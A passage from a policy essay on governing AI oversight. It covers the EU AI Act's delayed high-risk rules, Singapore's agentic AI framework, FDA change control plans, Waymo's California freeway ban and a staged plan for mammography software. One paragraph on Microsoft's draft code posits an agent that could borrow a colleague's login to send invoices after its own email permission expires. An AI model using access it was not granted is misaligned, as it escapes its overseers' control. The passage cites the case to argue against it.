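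Article 14 also contains no scale, so it does not specify how much more oversight the sole reader needs than the second opinion. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard that gives a company a presumption of compliance, and it covers quality management.

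The delay helped to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The high-risk rules, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 14 did not yet bind any hospital in Europe when Vara received its certificate. Evidence on whether the article improves oversight is at least a year away, and probably several.

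The Omnibus moved machinery out of the group to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, so that machinery law can deal with AI in machines, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. This reduces overlap between the two laws, and it also means that an AI-controlled press and an AI-based hiring tool could face differently worded oversight duties.

### Agents

Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, the organisation that deploys an agent assesses its risk, with autonomy as one factor among several. The potential harm from an error depends on the field in which the agent is used, the data and systems it can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions can be undone. The likelihood of an error depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure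 to outsiders. An agent that follows a fixed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its judgement.

The framework comes close to basing rules on both autonomy and consequence, and it also covers much of what integration measures. It asks organisations to decide which actions a person must approve, such as irreversible ones, and to check that this approval remains effective. The drawback of this flexibility is that two companies could assess the same agent differently, and neither has to show its assessment to a regulator.

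Microsoft's draft code instead applies one order of priorities to all of the company's own models. As THE Journal reported in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026), the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task if it can succeed only by working around the rules.

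A uniform rule has an advantage here because no one can weaken it by choosing a lower level. If an agent has to send 500 invoices by midnight and finds that its permission to send email has expired, it should leave them unsent under the code, even if it could borrow a colleague's login. That seems right both for an assistant that drafts emails and for an agent that runs all night. But the code cannot replace rules based on consequence, because it does not determine how much testing an agent needs before a company lets it handle invoices. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027, so the code has no results yet either.

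### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What it classifies | Who assigns the class | What changes at a higher step | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving laws and UN rules | A driving feature, by the role left to the driver | The manufacturer, checked by an authority in many countries | The driver may look away, the car must handle its own failures, and companies or operators take on duties | Older rules in force; Regulation 185 pending |
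| EASA | A whole AI system, by the user's authority | The applicant, with reasons | Stricter training and protection of skills; separate limits based on the severity of failure | Guidance and proposals |
| FDA | Software, by whether a clinician can review its basis, then by risk | The agency, although developers first judge whether they are exempt | Evidence and controls before sale | In force |
| US billing codes | A medical service, by the software's part in it | The American Medical Association's panel | No doctor's interpretation needed for payment | In use |
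| AI Act | A system, by its purpose | Mostly the provider | Testing, records and human oversight | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Singapore | An agent in a particular use | The deploying organisation | Tighter limits and more approval points | Voluntary |
| Microsoft | Nothing; one rule covers every model | Not applicable | Nothing | Draft |

Existing rules differ most on whether a level applies to a product or to the way someone uses it. SAE classifies whichever feature is switched on, and Singapore's framework classifies the particular use. EASA assigns the highest level that the system can reach. Suppose a company sells an image reader that can either give a second opinion or clear images on its own. In a hospital that uses it only for second opinions, it would be a low-level system by SAE's method, but by EASA's it would be level 3B in every hospital. EASA's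 approach is safer if hospitals might switch on the image-clearing function without telling anyone, but it burdens those that never will. The company could avoid that burden by selling a version without the function.

The rules also differ on how much weight a doctor's signature carries. By analogy with aviation, software that drafts a report for a doctor to sign would be at level 1B, since the doctor has full authority to change the draft. Billing rules class it as augmentative. The AI Act would treat both this software and software that acts as the sole reader as high-risk, and the FDA would regulate both as devices. The AI Act and the FDA are probably right not to let the signature determine how the software is regulated, but neither has a standard way to give credit to a hospital whose doctors demonstrably catch errors.

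Most of the schemes do little to protect users' skills. Only EASA's guidance calls for those skills to be both maintained and tested because of AI, and it is not binding. Its test comes at the end of training, so it could miss a skill that fades over the following year, although pilots already have regular proficiency checks. Singapore's framework warns that agents may take over the simple tasks on which new staff learn. It advises employers to provide enough training and practice to preserve basic skills, but it is voluntary and sets no test. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not require anyone to measure their competence. UN Regulation 171 requires the car to check the driver's attention, but not her ability to drive.

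The most concrete rule for radiologists predates current AI and does not use levels. Under American mammography rules, a doctor must have read at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years to go on reading them without requalifying. If a doctor read 1,500 in two years and software took over the share of images it labelled "normal" in the German PRAIM study, she would be left with about 650, below the minimum. Her clinic would then have to give the remaining images to fewer doctors. Because the rule counts only the number of mammograms read, a doctor who signed drafts without looking could probably still meet it.

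## Revising rules as systems, uses and people change

Most rules for driving, aviation and medicine classify a system before anyone depends on it. Three kinds of change can later make that classification wrong:

- **The system changes.** Its maker releases a new model, adds tools or retrains it on new data. The images it receives can also change, for example when a clinic buys a different scanner.
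- **Its use changes.** Doctors start to sign drafts by routine, or a hospital sends the software twice as many cases.
- **The people change.** Their skills fade, or they learn where the software goes wrong and get better at catching it.

It is easy to mistake one of these for another. Suppose radiologists correct 400 of 10,000 draft reports in January and only 200 in June. The software may have improved, the doctors may have stopped opening the images, or they may no longer be able to see what is wrong with them. Better software would justify lighter rules, while inattention or lost skill would call for stricter ones. Each explanation needs its own test:

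| What changed | Signal that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The system | The June version makes fewer (or more) errors than the January version on the same stored images |
| Its use | Doctors catch fewer planted errors or spend less time on each image, or a larger share of cases goes through the software |
| The people | Doctors score differently on old images with the software off, or their corrections are right more often than before |

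### Updates approved in advance

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to go back to the FDA before selling the new version. This is a poor fit for software that its maker could improve every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get permission for a range of updates at the start, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three documents, and the process runs roughly like this:

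1. The company describes the changes it plans, such as retraining its image reader to handle two more brands of scanner.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and release each change, including the score an update has to reach.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device.
5. The company tests each update as promised. If the update passes, the company can release it without a new application. If it fails or falls outside the plan, the plan gives no permission to release it.

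A plan generally has to keep the device within its intended use. A company could use a plan to improve a tool that gives a second opinion on mammograms, but not to turn it into software that clears them on its own. Yang and colleagues think such plans suit changes that a company can foresee and limit. The plans are less suitable for products built on large general-purpose models, whose behaviour can change in ways nobody planned.

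Testing the software alone can also miss how an update affects its users. For example, an old version might miss ten cancers a year, mostly in dense tissue. The doctors know this and catch eight of them, so two go undetected. The new version misses only six, but of a kind the doctors have not learned to look for. They catch about two, so about four go undetected even though the software has improved. A plan could guard against this by requiring the company to tell doctors which errors are new, and to test doctors and software together when the pattern of errors changes a lot.

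### What counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

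Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that reconfigured a second-opinion tool to clear images on its own could therefore be legally required to prove much of what the manufacturer previously had to.

The definition is hard to apply to some systems. Yang and colleagues point to continuously updated ones, where it is unclear which changes are material and who has to monitor them. For example, ten updates might each reduce the share of cancers found by half a percentage point. No single update would look substantial, but together they would reduce the share by five points. A simple remedy is to compare every update with both the originally assessed version and the previous one.

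The American plans and the European definition both mainly cover what the maker does. If a hospital's doctors stop opening the images, neither the software nor its stated purpose has changed, so neither mechanism requires anyone to act.

### Monitoring, incidents and dates

Monitoring after release could catch more of these changes. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers will have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Organisations that use the system will also have to monitor it and tell the provider about risks. Providers will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them, though most reports about medical devices will be made under medical-device law.

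Incident reports work best when something obviously goes wrong. Yang and colleagues warn of "silent failure", in which software seems to run normally while its usefulness declines. If a programme screens 100,000 women a year and about 600 of them have cancer, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% would mean 60 more missed cancers annually. Each would look like an ordinary miss, so nobody would have an incident to report. Yang and colleagues want minimum standards for how often hospitals check for such declines, with separate results for different groups of patients and an agreed response when performance drops.

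A review on a fixed date catches problems that nobody has noticed or wanted to report. California, for example, requires companies with driverless cars to make yearly updates to their plans for dealing with police and firefighters. Renewing an agent's autonomy certificate could serve the same purpose if the certificate had an expiry date. How often reviews take place has to suit the kind of change. An annual review is probably frequent enough for fading skills, but far too slow for a faulty software update.

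### Tracking quantities instead of categories

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that governance should follow these changes continuously. Their "dimensional governance" would place a system on three scales:

- **Decision authority:** who makes the decision, from a person whom the software advises to software that may decide by itself in a defined area.
- **Process autonomy:** how far the system runs without anyone supervising it or stepping in.
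- **Accountability:** how people and organisations share responsibility for the result, and what an injured person can do about it.

Engin and Hand would keep categories but define them as ranges on these scales. Doctors similarly calculate body mass index from height and weight, then classify people as "overweight" from 25 and "obese" from 30. Lenders also change their thresholds over time, requiring a higher credit score in a recession than in a boom.

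Crossing some thresholds would trigger different duties. When people can no longer check every output, an organisation would have to start auditing samples. When software moves from advising to in effect deciding, the organisation would need a stronger way to override it and a formal record of who is responsible. Engin and Hand give the example of software that helps dispatch ambulances and other emergency services. At first, dispatchers make the decisions. As the city relies on the software more, it acts in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers, although nobody has reclassified the software.

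The approach deals well with oversight that exists in name only. If doctors gradually stopped changing the mammogram reports that software drafts for them, the software would move up the scale of decision authority, but its level on a design-based scale would stay the same.

The main difficulty is measurement. Engin and Hand acknowledge that placing systems on the scales is hard. They suggest that a hospital track how often clinicians override the software, how the software responds to unexpected inputs, and how technical and medical teams hand over responsibility. The March 2026 revision of Engin's *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (2025) still lists validated measures as future work, along with studies that follow real deployments over time.

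Of the three scales, process autonomy is fairly easy to measure, since a hospital can count the cases that finish without anyone acting. Decision authority is harder, because override rates are ambiguous unless the hospital also plants errors. Accountability may not be a quantity at all. A contract can split liability between a hospital and a software company, and a regulator can record that split, but it is not clear what an accountability score of 0.6 would mean.

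Even a good measure will vary by chance. Suppose a rule reclassifies drafting software when doctors correct fewer than 1.5% of its drafts in a month. At a hospital with 500 drafts a month, where doctors correct 2% on average, the rate will fall below the threshold in about one month in five even though nothing has changed. Requiring two low months in a row would reduce this to about one pair of months in 20, but the rule would react a month later. Engin and Hand compare this danger to a statistical model that reacts to noise, and they want rules to adapt deliberately rather than as fast as possible.

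A regulator could probably enforce a threshold on a quantity it can define precisely and audit, such as the share of planted errors that doctors catch. It would struggle to enforce one on how often doctors override the software, because a hospital could meet it by telling its doctors to change a word in every twentieth draft. The regulator also needs authority over the right organisation. The FDA mostly regulates products and leaves medical practice to others, so a screening programme or an insurer might have to enforce limits on how doctors rely on software. Engin and Hand's more modest proposal, to keep the AI Act's categories as a minimum and track the quantities within them, seems much easier to put into practice.

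### Waymo in November 2026

California's dispute with Waymo shows how permission for a system can be revised without changing its level of autonomy. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 and recalled about 4,000 cars over 13 incidents involving closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* It began restoring the trips on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

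Waymo's filings list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles pointed to three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame and another that tried to pass police cars slowing traffic in San Francisco. These incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

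Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the company kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets and still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The cars remained at level 4 throughout, even those with a specialist on board, because SAE assigns levels by a system's design. California reduced the cars' operating domain, taking them off freeways but leaving them on city streets. If it could only have permitted or banned level 4, it would have had to allow the cars on both or on neither.

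The state had prepared for this kind of decision. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), published in April, describes powers to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather its cars may drive in. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. A company seeking a permit for public service must have tested its cars for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended operating domain, according to California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*. (Heavy commercial vehicles have a separate, higher minimum.)

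Levels still determine which cars need a permit, but the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* lets the department use any relevant information to decide whether a car reaches level 3. This should make it somewhat harder for a manufacturer to avoid the permit rules by assigning its car a lower level.

### A good record and a specific fault

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company estimates that it had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries, than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was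 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

These figures are compatible with the ban. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so the incidents would not appear in crash statistics, although a car in a construction zone clearly endangers the people working there. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven in the past. But if passengers drive themselves on the freeway instead, some will crash, and the overall record suggests the harm could be significant. Limiting the ban to freeways at least keeps most of the service's benefits.

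On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

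A company's announcement that it has fixed a fault is weak evidence that the fault is gone. Federal investigators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the update. The corrective measures in May did not keep the cars out of construction zones. Regulators should therefore treat a fix as another change to the system that needs its own test.

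To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A numerical standard would help both Waymo and the department, but it could be hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 closures without a mistake. Most of those would have to be simulated, with real closures used to check that the simulation is realistic.

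Waymo is an easy case in one respect. Its system changed and its use spread to a new kind of road, but its cars had no driver whose skill or attention could fade.

### A revision plan for the image reader

Breast screening has to deal with all three kinds of change. Consider a programme that screens 100,000 women a year and wants to move its software from second opinion to sole reader of low-risk images. If the software labels the same share of images "normal" as in the German PRAIM study, that would eventually be about 57,000 images a year. The programme could move in four stages, with limits that it agrees before it starts:

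| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Measure of unaided skill | When to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Second opinion | Doctors find more cancers with the software than without it, at an acceptable recall rate | Test every doctor before the software arrives | Doctors do worse with the software than without it |
| 2. Trial run: doctors read every image before they see the "normal" label | Stable results at stage 1 | Repeat the test every year | The software would have missed more than one cancer per 5,000 images it labelled normal |
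| 3. Sole reader of the 20,000 clearest images | At least 15,000 such images with no missed cancer, including enough from each type of scanner | Test twice a year | Rechecks exceed the agreed limit, or the software or a scanner changes without a test |
| 4. Sole reader of all low-risk images | The same evidence for the remaining low-risk images, a year at stage 3, and acceptable interval-cancer results from stage 2 | Test twice a year, and rehearse a return to human reading | As at stage 3, or interval cancers exceed the agreed limit |

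If the trial run found one missed cancer, the programme would need about 24,000 images instead of 15,000 to reach the same confidence. The trial run also reveals only the cancers that doctors find, so stage 4 cannot start until the interval cancers are known.

Moving from stage 2 to stage 3 changes what the software is for, so it would need new approval in both the United States and Europe unless the product, like Vara's, was already approved for sole reading. Updates within a stage could follow a plan approved in advance.

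Stored images make those updates fairly easy to check. The programme can run the new version on last year's images and see where it disagrees with the old one. Doctors have already read every image that the old version referred to them, so the programme has their findings for the images that only the new version would clear. Doctors would need to read only the images that the old version cleared and the new one would refer, and these might reveal cancers that the old version missed.

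Doctors have to recheck a large share of the cleared images for the checks to be useful. At stage 4, software that misses one cancer per 5,000 images would miss about 11 a year. Doctors who recheck a tenth of the cleared images should find about one of these. If the programme set its alarm at four or more missed cancers found in a year, to keep false alarms rare, and the miss rate then tripled, the alarm would have only a 44% chance of going off within a year. If doctors rechecked half of the images and the alarm were set at 11, the chance would be about 95%. Both figures assume that doctors find every cancer in the images they recheck, so the real chances would be lower.

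Tests of unaided skill are also noisy. If a test contains 50 cancers, a doctor who finds 80% in the long run could easily score from 69% to 91%. The programme should therefore base its decisions on the average across all its doctors, and use individual scores mainly to offer training. It should also draw the images from a large collection so that doctors don't recognise them.

The response to a bad result should depend on what has changed. If the software starts to miss cancers, doctors should resume reading the images at once, or the programme should postpone screening until they can. If the doctors' skill has declined while the software still works well, abruptly returning to human reading would give 57,000 more images to doctors who are out of practice. It would be better to stop expanding the software's role and give doctors back a share of the normal images, with feedback on what they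 miss. If doctors get better at spotting the software's errors, that might justify fewer restrictions on the images they still read, but not on those they never see.

The programme can move back only if it still has people to do the reading. It should keep enough staff, or a firm agreement with another programme, until stage 4 has run well for at least a year. After that, it could rely more on postponing appointments.

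### Is frequent revision worth it?

This testing costs money, but the reading may cost fairly little. At the 16 to 30 seconds per image that PRAIM's radiologists typically took, rechecking half of the 57,000 images would take about 130 to 240 hours a year, or three to six weeks of one radiologist's time. Building the test sets, maintaining the records and analysing the results would probably cost more. Small programmes could share that work, although pooled results could hide a fault at a single site.

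The effect on users is the stronger objection. Doctors learn from experience which images the software misreads, and an update can make that knowledge useless. A programme that changed its thresholds every month could lose gains like those that practice may have brought in the MASAI trial, and its doctors might start ignoring the announcements.

This is a good reason to change the rules rarely, but a programme could still collect data all the time. It could review its stage once a year and act between reviews only when there is a danger to patients. Restrictions should take effect quickly, while extensions of the software's role can wait for the review.

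Software updates are more difficult, because delaying them can also harm patients. If a new version would find 20 more cancers a year, holding it back for six months means finding ten of them later or not at all. The comparison on stored images can help the programme decide whether to wait. If the new version makes fewer errors of the kinds doctors already know, the programme should release it straight away. If it makes new kinds of error, doctors need to see examples before they start working with it.
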